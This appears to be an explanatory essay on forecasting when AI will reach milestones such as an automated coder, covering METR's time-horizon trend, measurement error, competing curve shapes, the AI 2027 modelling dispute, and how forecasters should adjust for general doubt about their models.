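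Some of these trends broke, and the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks aren't large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. But they left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period. Forecasters at the time could not have known which technologies these would be, so they would probably have made larger errors.

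Solar panels show how wide the range of such a forecast can be. Their cost had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, reaching 82 cents per watt in 2013. The corrected formula gives a median price for 2030 of about 15 cents, with an 80% interval from 4 to 56 cents. One standard deviation of error equals about ten years of average progress, so even with the right model and a long record, a forecaster looking 17 years ahead could easily get the date of a given price wrong by a decade.

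A well-known rival to this model is Wright's law, under which cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever produced, and not directly on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two and finds that in the vast majority of cases their forecasts missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Averaging the two forecasts would have removed little of this shared error.

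### How METR builds its trend

AI forecasters have a much shorter record to extrapolate, and the quantity is harder to measure than a price. Many of them use METR's series of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable human times and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

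AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each system, METR fits a curve for the chance $p$ of completing a task of length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. METR plots the logarithm of $h$ against each system's release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

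By May 2026 these tasks had become too easy for the best systems, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results on a new set that includes much longer tasks. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public systems had reached 27 hours. These figures are for tasks with checkable answers. The update also tested open-ended work, where the systems did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new evaluations designed by AI systems useful, and that the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

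The pace has changed before. When METR (2026) re-estimated the series in January, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, or about six and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so it shows no sign of a slowdown yet. The difference matters a lot for long forecasts, since fifteen doublings take four and a half years at the recent pace and eight years at the long-run pace.

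### Measurement error matters less than it seems

The error bars on individual systems are very wide. *The Autonomous Frontier* puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry examined the choices behind time horizon estimates. He thought the largest source of uncertainty was the selection of tasks, which often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Using other reasonable forms for the success curve also lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% time horizons by up to 100%.

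One of Barry's tests shows that, with the standard curve, better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. When Barry changed the data so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. In the original data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% later.

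Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. In a noisy set, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the best systems. His rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

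These errors, like the tenfold overestimate in the earlier example, look much smaller when converted into dates. If METR overestimates every system's time horizon by a factor of two, forecast dates are too early by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Even the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about two doublings above the central estimate, or seven to eight months of progress.

An error that changes the slope would be more serious, because it grows with every doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked for one by carrying the uncertainty about human completion times through the entire calculation. A systematic error in those times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For a milestone 15 doublings away, a 10% change would shift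 the forecast date by about five months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the true doubling time could be different.

### Four curves through the same data

All of this assumes exponential growth. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. It also noted that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

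Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested the choice again with more recent data, using item-response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered different questions. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of a task's length, but each task also has a random deviation, because two tasks that take a person an hour may not be equally hard for an AI.

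Moss modelled ability as a function of a system's release date and tried four shapes for the curve. In the linear model, ability rises at a constant rate and time horizons grow exponentially. In the quadratic model, ability accelerates and growth is superexponential. The power-law model can bend upward or downward, though the data favoured upward. The saturating model is an S-curve with a ceiling.

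All four models fitted the data about equally well. Moss scored them on how well they predicted data left out of the fitting, using a version of the logarithmic score summed over the dataset. The totals differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. But the models gave very different dates for reaching long time horizons. The table below leaves out the saturating model, which almost never reached those horizons.

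| Shape of ability over time | One-month time horizon: mean date | 95% interval | 125-year time horizon: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 to May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 to Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 to Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 to Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 to Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |

The linear and quadratic models predict dates 10 months apart for the one-month work threshold and 31 months apart for the 125-year threshold, which Moss connects with the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. The two thresholds are about 10.6 doublings apart, which take 46 months in the linear model and 25 in the quadratic one.

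Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. A forecaster could still have reported an interval for that date that looked as credible as the others.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly upward power law would fit the full period well. When Moss refitted the models to all the data, their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. However, the older systems add a kink to the trend that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

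The dates also depend on how the milestone is defined. If it requires an 80% rather than a 50% chance of success on a randomly chosen task of the given length, the mean date for 125-year tasks moves from July 2032 to August 2034 in the linear model and from December 2029 to December 2030 in the quadratic model. The 80% dates are less reliable than the 50% dates. Kwa pointed out that Moss's method gave one recent system an 80% time horizon of about 5 minutes, whereas METR had estimated 42 minutes.

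Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because they treat the noisy human times as exact. Moss says of the choice between curves, "Your priors rule here."

The November update doesn't settle the matter either. The linear model's doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's new figure of 3.6 months is just below that range, which is mild evidence for acceleration and stronger evidence against saturation. But Kinniment and colleagues put the best time horizon at 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. That is one doubling every 4.2 months, almost exactly the linear model's rate. Each comparison spans different sets of tasks, so neither deserves much weight.

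### Mixing two of the curves

A forecaster who finds the linear and quadratic models equally believable can combine them in a mixture, with a 50% weight on each, and calculate the mixture's spread using the law of total variance from the first section.

If each model's forecast is roughly a bell curve, its 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations. The linear interval is 28 months long, so its standard deviation is about 7 months. The quadratic interval is 44 months long, which makes its standard deviation about 11 months. The means are 31 months apart, so each is 15.5 months from the mean of the mixture. The total variance, in months squared, is

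$$\frac{7.1^2 + 11.2^2}{2} + 15.5^2 \approx 88 + 240 = 328.$$

The standard deviation of the mixture is about 18 months. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the gap between the curves, and the rest comes from uncertainty within each curve.

Better measurement of the usual kind would therefore narrow the forecast only slightly. If METR ran enough tasks to halve each model's standard deviation without changing its mean, the standard deviation of the mixture would fall only from 18 months to 16. To narrow the forecast much further, the forecaster needs evidence that favours one curve shape over the other, and the earlier calculations on detecting acceleration suggest that this evidence may come late.

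The mixture also has two peaks, one around the end of 2029 and the other in mid-2032. Its mean falls between them, in spring 2031, which is not a likely time under either model. The probability density there is about half of what it is at the earlier peak and a third of what it is at the later one. A forecast of "2031, give or take 18 months" would be centered on the dip between the peaks. The 80% interval, from March 2029 to January 2033, is less misleading, but it also hides the dip.

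The data don't require equal weights on the two models, and for a question like this, the weight on the quadratic model largely determines the forecast. The linear model gives less than a 1% chance of reaching the 125-year threshold before 2031, while the quadratic model gives about 87%. The combined chance is 18% with 20% of the weight on the quadratic model, 44% with equal weights, and 70% with 80% on the quadratic model.

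The bell-curve approximation is rough, since the quadratic interval extends 17 months before its mean and 27 months after it. A more exact calculation would shift these numbers somewhat, but the gap between the means would still have the largest effect.

### Curves that level off

In Moss's fits, the saturating model matched the past data as well as the other models did, but ability almost always levelled off before reaching even a one-month time horizon. Fitting an S-curve requires estimating the height of its ceiling along with its other parameters, and data from only the rising part of the curve provide little information about that height. The same data are also compatible with higher ceilings or with no ceiling.

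Adding such a model to a mixture changes the late end of a forecast far more than the early end. The next table shows the effect of giving the saturating model some weight and splitting the rest equally between the linear and quadratic models. The saturating model is assumed never to reach 125 years.

| Weight on the saturating model | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
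| None | March 2029 | July 2031 | January 2033 |
| 5% | March 2029 | September 2031 | April 2033 |
| 20% | April 2029 | February 2032 | None |

Giving a 5% weight to a curve that never reaches the threshold makes little difference to the forecast. A 20% weight moves the 10th percentile by only a month or two and the median by seven months, but it leaves the 80% interval with no upper end. The forecast then gives only an 80% chance that the threshold will ever be reached, so it has no 90th percentile.

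Few people who expect current methods to level off think progress would stop forever, since a new method could start another S-curve. A forecaster who gives 20% to saturation therefore also needs a distribution for how long the stall would last. METR's data can't supply one, because the series contains no stalls. She would need other evidence, perhaps how long other technologies have stalled, and her 90th percentile would depend almost entirely on it.

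### Does each doubling mean the same amount of progress?

On METR's chart of task lengths, the step from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same size as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because each is a tenfold increase. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI. They refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems, letting difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as tasks get longer, rather than assuming it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length.

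Task difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose in nearly a straight line. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On data left out of the fitting, the new models did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures the researchers tried, mostly because they gave better estimates for systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

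Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After a simple rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published points almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). The straight line on METR's chart may describe steadily rising ability better than it describes time horizons.

For a forecaster, this splits the question about the shape of the curve in two. The time horizon is the length of task whose difficulty matches the AI's ability. If $a(t)$ is ability at time $t$ and $f(x)$ is the difficulty of tasks whose log length is $x$, then the log time horizon is

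$$x(t) = f^{-1}(a(t)).$$

Suppose ability rises at a constant rate. If $f$ is a straight line, time horizons grow exponentially. If difficulty rises more slowly as tasks get longer, so that $f$ flattens, the same steady progress produces superexponential growth. If $f$ steepens, because very long projects require skills that shorter ones don't, growth in time horizons slows.

Measuring the trend in ability won't show which of these will happen. METR's older set, which Nguyen and Fithian used, had no tasks longer than 30 hours. A 125-year task is 13 to 15 doublings longer, depending on whether a year means working hours or calendar hours. The researchers see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising linearly over that range. Moss's linear and quadratic models both assume that it does, so mixing them doesn't account for this doubt.

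### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

An argument from 2025 shows what can happen when a forecaster has to choose a curve's shape without such data. The *AI 2027* scenario came with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the model, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, replied.

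The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and extrapolated it to a threshold. Its authors gave exponential and superexponential growth a little over 40% each. In the superexponential version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The waits form a geometric series, so $n$ doublings take

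$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1} = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}.$$

However large $n$ is, the total is always less than 45 months. The threshold therefore hardly matters, as the following figures show.

| Threshold, in working time | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
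| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |
| No upper limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was 10 years, and a co-author's was 1.5 months. This is a huge disagreement about what the job requires. It changes the date by 28 months under steady growth but by only 8 months under the superexponential curve. (The full model then shortened both waits by assuming that AI would speed up research.)

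The physicist objected that the choice of curve had largely determined the answer. Another reader had changed the starting time horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The most likely date therefore hardly depended on how capable AI is today, so it must have come from the model's other assumptions.

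The critique also included an earlier result similar to Moss's. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's early data, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were nearly indistinguishable. When extrapolated to 2030, one curve had reached infinity, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

Lifland agreed that the choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally have included uncertainty about it. He still found his own curve more plausible than the physicist's alternative. His main reason was that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from 1-day to 10-day tasks, because the 1,000-year tasks require few new skills. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, he expected $f$ to flatten. The physicist expected the opposite for AI, because an amateur can do a week's job by following tutorials but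 a year's job takes real experience, and because there are far fewer examples of long projects to train on. METR's tasks were too short for either of them to test this.

They also disagreed about whether to include factors for which there is no evidence. The physicist wanted strong empirical or conceptual support for every complication and preferred METR's plain exponential. Lifland answered that forecasters can't get such support for every important factor, and that a rough guess is better than leaving a factor out. He added that someone who accepted the rest of the model, but was very confident that growth had no built-in acceleration, should still give more than a 10% chance to superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

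The physicist was right about the curve. The model allowed for uncertainty in the first doubling time, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, but it originally made each later doubling exactly 10% shorter than the one before. Every superexponential run therefore had to reach its threshold within ten times its first doubling time, and no run could accelerate for two years and then settle down. Lifland later made the 10% figure uncertain too, which widened the range of possible runs but kept them in the same family of curves.

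An interval computed inside one model, whether simple or complicated, measures how uncertain the date would be if that model had the right form. The plain exponential is a good description of the past because it has fewer arbitrary parts, but anyone who forecasts with it alone puts 100% of the weight on one shape. In Moss's results, doing so gives a standard deviation of 7 months for the 125-year threshold, compared with 18 months for the even mixture.

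## How general doubt about a model should change its forecast

A forecaster who doubts the shape of a curve can list other shapes and weight them. But often her doubt is vaguer. She has built the best model she can and knows that similar models have failed, but can't say what is wrong with this one. She could widen her forecast, move it later or leave it alone, and people have argued for each.

### An argument that doubt means later dates

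In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) presented the case for moving forecasts later in order to attack it. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations with people who forecast AI from facts about the brain. Its main target is a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. That report used the size of the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Yudkowsky would not name his own median, but he admitted he acted as if it fell well before 2050.

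A character called Humbali thinks Yudkowsky's forecast is too confident. He points out that Yudkowsky puts more probability into each of the years before 2050 than Open Philanthropy does. That gives Yudkowsky's forecast lower entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Humbali argues that anyone who might be wrong should be less confident, which he takes to mean moving towards the distribution with the highest possible entropy. Open Philanthropy's forecast is closer to that distribution. He concludes that the possibility of error should make Yudkowsky's median later, even if no specific error has been identified.

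Yudkowsky replies that the argument proves too much. Suppose someone notes that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and guesses that it will take about as long again. This forecast has far higher entropy than Open Philanthropy's, but it implies only a 1% or 2% chance of AGI in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that he would call such a low estimate overconfident.

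Humbali then retreats to a median of about 30 years, with probability spread over the next century. He says this is the least certain forecast possible, because a wider spread would mean betting against AGI within 30 years and a narrower one would mean betting on it. But the same argument could defend a median of 5 years or 300 years. Yudkowsky considers the 30-year median just one more guess, based on reasoning he has already rejected.

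In an earlier scene, set in 1988, Humbali wants an uncertain forecaster to center her distribution on 2010, the date the roboticist Hans Moravec had derived from the computing power of the brain. (Some readers thought this unfair to Moravec, who also wrote about dates around 2030.) By 2020, Humbali wants the distribution centered on 2050. He calls both dates the neutral starting point, though each is the forecast that people around him took seriously at the time.

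People can also keep asking a forecaster "what if you're wrong?", and the question sounds just as forceful after she has adjusted for it as it did before. If she responds each time by giving 30% of the weight to a fallback forecast and 70% to her current one, her original model has only 17% of the weight after five rounds.

Yudkowsky thinks the useful question is which way a forecast is probably wrong. "It is very easy to worry that one might be wrong," he writes, but much harder to see in which direction. He moves his own dates somewhat later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. He also argues that estimates like Open Philanthropy's are too late, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to build AI than the one those estimates assume.

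His imaginary opponents reasonably reply that the same reasoning would have led Moravec in 1988 to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some weight. Knowing that one input to a forecast is too high doesn't show that the forecast date is too late, since the other inputs may be wrong in the opposite direction.

### Why a later forecast can look less certain

Humbali says that he and Yudkowsky could simply calculate the entropies, and he is right. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

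$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Someone who knows only that a die has six sides can therefore choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which gives each side a probability of one sixth. For a continuous quantity such as a waiting time, entropy is calculated with an integral over the probability density instead of a sum over outcomes.

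Unlike the roll of a die, a waiting time has no upper limit, so no distribution over it has the most entropy. A uniform distribution over the next thousand years has higher entropy than one over the next hundred, and one over the next ten thousand has higher entropy still. A forecaster who followed Humbali's advice literally would therefore keep pushing her median back forever.

She can prevent this by setting limits. Suppose she knows only that the wait will be between 1 and 100 years. The maximum-entropy distribution is then uniform, but she still has to choose which quantity it is uniform in. She could use the wait itself, its logarithm, or the speed of progress, meaning the fraction of the distance left today that AI covers each year. At a tenth per year, the wait is 10 years.

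| Uniform in | Median wait | Chance of arrival within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The wait in years | 50.5 years | 9% |
| The logarithm of the wait | 10 years | 50% |
| The speed of progress | 2 years | 91% |

Each row has maximum entropy on its own scale. All three describe someone who knows only the same two limits, but the chance of arrival within 10 years ranges from 9% to 91%.

The lognormal distribution from the first section shows how this affects Humbali's comparison. With median $m$ and log standard deviation $\sigma$, its entropy in years is

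$$h = \ln m + \ln \sigma + 1.42.$$

Doubling the median adds as much entropy as doubling $\sigma$, so a forecaster who moves her median from 6 years to 12 appears less certain even if she is just as sure in relative terms. If she measures entropy on the logarithmic scale, which reflects relative rather than absolute width, the $\ln m$ term disappears and the two forecasts are equally uncertain. Humbali's calculation therefore treats the lateness of Open Philanthropy's forecast as a form of humility.

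Maximum entropy is a sensible method when a forecaster has definite constraints. The lognormal, for example, is the maximum-entropy distribution for someone who knows only the mean and variance of the logarithm of the wait. But "I might be wrong" isn't such a constraint, and it doesn't specify a scale.

### Where the mistake might be

One reader who took up Yudkowsky's challenge to refute Humbali thought that a forecaster's distribution must already include her uncertainty, so her median shouldn't move until she sees new evidence. This is right about her final beliefs. If she already expects that thinking about her own fallibility will move her median to 2040, it should be there now. But a model's output isn't yet her final belief, because it includes only the doubts she programmed into it. She still has to adjust it once for the rest.

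Another reader suggested that the maximum-entropy distribution might be a truncated bell curve, since spreading the probability evenly over the time until protons decay was obviously wrong. Someone asked what standard deviation the curve should have.

The longest reply considered mistakes a forecaster could have made. If she misread the evidence, she should undo whatever she concluded from it, which can make her more confident. For example, a physicist who thinks she has seen a phone fall upwards becomes very unsure about gravity, then sure again when she learns she was mistaken. The forecaster may instead have misjudged how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. If she knows that she usually errs in one direction, she should correct for that. If she doesn't know the direction, she should trust the evidence less and move back towards her prior, the probabilities she held before she saw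 it.

The commenter thought this should be a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that take less information to state. Coin tosses show how this differs from a maximum-entropy prior. Someone with a maximum-entropy prior considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely, so she gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss even after 20 heads in a row, and no number of tosses would change that forecast. Someone with a simplicity prior might give a one in a thousand chance to the coin always landing heads, and otherwise assume it is fair. After 20 heads, she would be 99.9% sure that it always lands heads.

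The third mistake is leaving out the right hypothesis, which the commenter thought forecasters do nearly all the time. The remedy is to ask what the missing hypotheses probably have in common. A forecaster can't describe an AI method nobody has invented, but she can say people will adopt it only if it works better or costs less than existing methods. Often she should also widen her forecast to include the kinds of surprises that have happened before. The commenter objected only to widening it as a display of modesty.

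This is the best of the replies, but the simplicity prior helps less with timelines than with coins, because people who agree to fall back on simplicity can still disagree about which hypothesis is simple. In the METR data from the previous section, the prior would favor steady exponential growth over accelerating growth, since a straight line takes fewer numbers to describe than a curve, and that makes the forecast later. But "AI speeds up AI research" is also a simple idea, and it makes the forecast earlier. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky's case for dates before 2050 also came from a few simple regularities.

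### Adding a fallback to a forecast

The law of total probability shows where general doubt belongs in a forecast. If $w$ is the chance that the model is badly wrong, then

$$P(T \le t) = (1-w)\,P(T \le t \mid \text{model right}) + w\,P(T \le t \mid \text{model wrong}).$$

The forecaster's model supplies the first probability on the right-hand side. She needs a fallback for the second, which is a forecast of what happens if her model fails. Doubting the model raises her probability of early arrival if the fallback's probability is higher than the model's, and lowers it if the fallback's is lower.

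Suppose a forecaster's model gives a lognormal distribution for the wait, with a median of 6 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong. For that case, she could fall back on a distribution that is uniform over the next 100 years, or on one that is uniform in the logarithm of the wait, from 1 year to 100.

| | Model alone | 30% on the uniform fallback | 30% on the log-uniform fallback |
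|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 6 years | 8.7 years | 6.5 years |
| 80% interval | 2.2 to 17 years | 2.5 to 67 years | 2.0 to 28 years |
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 8.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Chance of a wait over 25 years | 4% | 25% | 12% |

Both fallbacks widen the forecast and move its median later, but they have opposite effects on the chance of arrival within two years. The model itself gives an 8.5% chance, compared with 2% for the uniform fallback and 15% for the log-uniform one. Humbali's conclusion therefore holds for the median in this example, but for a planner who cares about the next two years, whether doubt raises or lowers the chance of arrival depends on which fallback is used.

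The medians move later only because the model's median is earlier than the fallbacks' medians of 50 and 10 years. If the model's median had been 20 years, the log-uniform fallback would have made the forecast earlier.

A good argument for the logarithmic scale is that someone who has no idea how long a wait will be should get the same answer in months as in years. A log-uniform distribution meets this requirement because it keeps its shape when the units change. But it still needs a shortest and a longest possible wait, and the forecast depends heavily on both. If the shortest possible wait is a tenth of a year instead of one year, the fallback's chance of arrival within 2 years rises from 15% to 43%.

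The forecaster can gradually learn whether 30% was the right weight by waiting, but this may take too long to be useful. If two years go by without the milestone, the weight on the uniform fallback rises from 30% to only 31%, because such an early arrival was also unlikely under the model. After ten years without it, the weight reaches 60%. To learn faster, she needs a model and a fallback that also predict things she can check sooner.

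### A fallback based on the history of AI research

One commenter complained that Yudkowsky called forecasting from biology a trick that never works but didn't say which method works better. The same complaint applies to general doubt, because a forecaster who takes weight off her model has to put it somewhere, and the two fallbacks above came only from a choice of scale.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to find a more substantial justification for a fallback forecast. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year she learns how much time, labor and computing power have gone into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. She learns nothing else about what AI can do. Davidson asked what probability she should assign to AGI being built by a given year.

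He started with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace devised for repeated trials with an unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, and each failure shifts weight towards the lower values. After $n$ failures in a row, the probability of at least one success in the next $k$ trials is

$$\frac{k}{n + k + 1}.$$

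If each year since 1956 is one trial, AI research had failed 64 times by the end of 2020. The probability of AGI within the next 16 years, by the end of 2036, was therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

Under this rule, the median wait is one year more than the time already spent trying, so the forecast depends heavily on when the count starts. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. Starting with our species 50,000 years ago gives the 50,000-year median that Yudkowsky used against Humbali.

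The table shows the results at the end of 2026 if the forecaster uses Laplace's rule as her fallback, again with 30% weight. In the last row, the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests.

| Year the count starts | Fallback's median wait | Median wait of the whole forecast | Chance of arrival within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 71 years | 8.5 years | 6.8% |
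| 2000 | 27 years | 7.7 years | 8.0% |
| 2012 | 15 years | 7.0 years | 9.5% |

The model alone gave an 8.5% chance of arrival within 2 years. Allowing for doubt about the model lowers that chance if the forecaster starts counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and raises it if she starts from modern neural networks.

Davidson saw a worse problem with Laplace's rule. Before any trials it gives the first one a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given even odds of AGI within a year. He replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability $f$ that a forecaster has to choose. In the version he used for most of his estimates, the probability of success in the next $k$ trials becomes

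$$\frac{k}{n + k + \frac{1}{f} - 1}.$$

Setting $f$ to one half gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson chose $f$ by considering broad classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favored values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He called the results semi-informative priors because they use some information about technology in general but none about how far AI has come.

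With an $f$ of 1 in 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4%. The starting year then has little effect, since moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability only from 4.2% to 4.8%. The choice of $f$ now has a much larger effect, with Davidson's favored range for $f$ giving probabilities from 1.5% to 9%. He acknowledged that choosing $f$ takes highly subjective judgment.

Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial. When a trial is a given percentage increase in all the research done so far, his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. When it is a given percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, the estimate rises to 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years before 2036 contain many trials. He took a weighted average of these versions and assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. His final estimate was 8% by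 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036 is a careful answer to the question he asked, and he meant people to update it with other evidence. But it makes a poor fallback for someone who doubts a particular model. If she doubts a forecast based on time horizons, she may question how METR measures them or whether the trend will continue, but she still knows that AI can now do some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. The isolated woman in Davidson's example has never heard of this. A fallback should drop only what depends on the suspect model, and in 2026 that gives much earlier dates than Davidson's estimate.

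### How three forecasters allowed for their doubts

Professional forecasters rarely write down a fallback. More often they adjust their model's output by judgment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each explained how they did this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August forecast from the first section.

Their shared model tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The three methods estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Two extend the trends in time horizons and coding uplift. The third relates AI ability to the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on a combined index of benchmarks. It then relies on a guess about what that revenue will be when an Automated Coder arrives.

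Each forecaster chose his own inputs and weights, then adjusted the result. They ended up with these dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Absolute width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

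They had the same model and largely the same evidence, yet Lifland's interval is more than ten times as wide as Kokotajlo's.

Lifland set his forecast later than the model's to allow for mistakes in it that nobody had found. He had done the same with the model behind *AI 2027*, which the physicist criticized. That model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had said 2030, which by August looked closer to the truth. He adjusted less this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also guessed that shortages of training data would slow progress a little.

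His reason supports moving the forecast in a particular direction and comes from experience, as Yudkowsky thought such reasons should. But that experience is with only one earlier model, and the milestone it forecast still hadn't arrived.

Halstead listed several specific things the model left out. He expected companies to spend more on AI infrastructure than the model assumed, and early results suggested that AI was already as good as human experts at judging which research ideas are promising. Both would make the forecast earlier. But progress might be slower because people can't rely on AI systems' judgment or honesty. After also accounting for unknown unknowns, he cut his probability for January 2030 from 70% to 60% and for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, as described in the first section.

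Cuts of this size would result from giving a weight of 12% to 15% to a fallback that is uniform over the next 100 years, or a weight of about 23% to the log-uniform distribution. Halstead didn't say he had either in mind, and we can't tell from his two figures which is closer. As in the worked example, the two fallbacks would differ over the next couple of years, for which his cuts provide no evidence.

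By contrast, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because his three methods gave similar results. He also moved his forecast a month earlier because events seemed to be following the *AI 2027* scenario at about 75% of its pace, which pointed to mid-2027.

### When one person's methods agree

Whether Kokotajlo should have become more confident depends on what the methods have in common. Suppose each method's error is the sum of two parts,

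$$\text{error}_i = c + e_i,$$

where $c$ is the common error and $e_i$ is specific to method $i$. The gaps between the methods depend only on the $e_i$. If the methods agree closely, the specific errors are probably small, but $c$ could still be any size.

Suppose the common error $c$ and each method's own error $e_i$ all have a standard deviation of 12 months. Before anyone compares the three methods, their average has a standard deviation of 13.9 months. If they then agree so perfectly that every $e_i$ must be zero, the standard deviation falls only to 12 months. Without a common error, it would have fallen from 6.9 months to zero.

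Kokotajlo's methods all fed into the same larger model, and he chose the inputs to all of them. He wrote that he guessed the inputs before seeing the results, which guards against choosing inputs to reach a date he favored. But AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen some results before he set his inputs for coding uplift.

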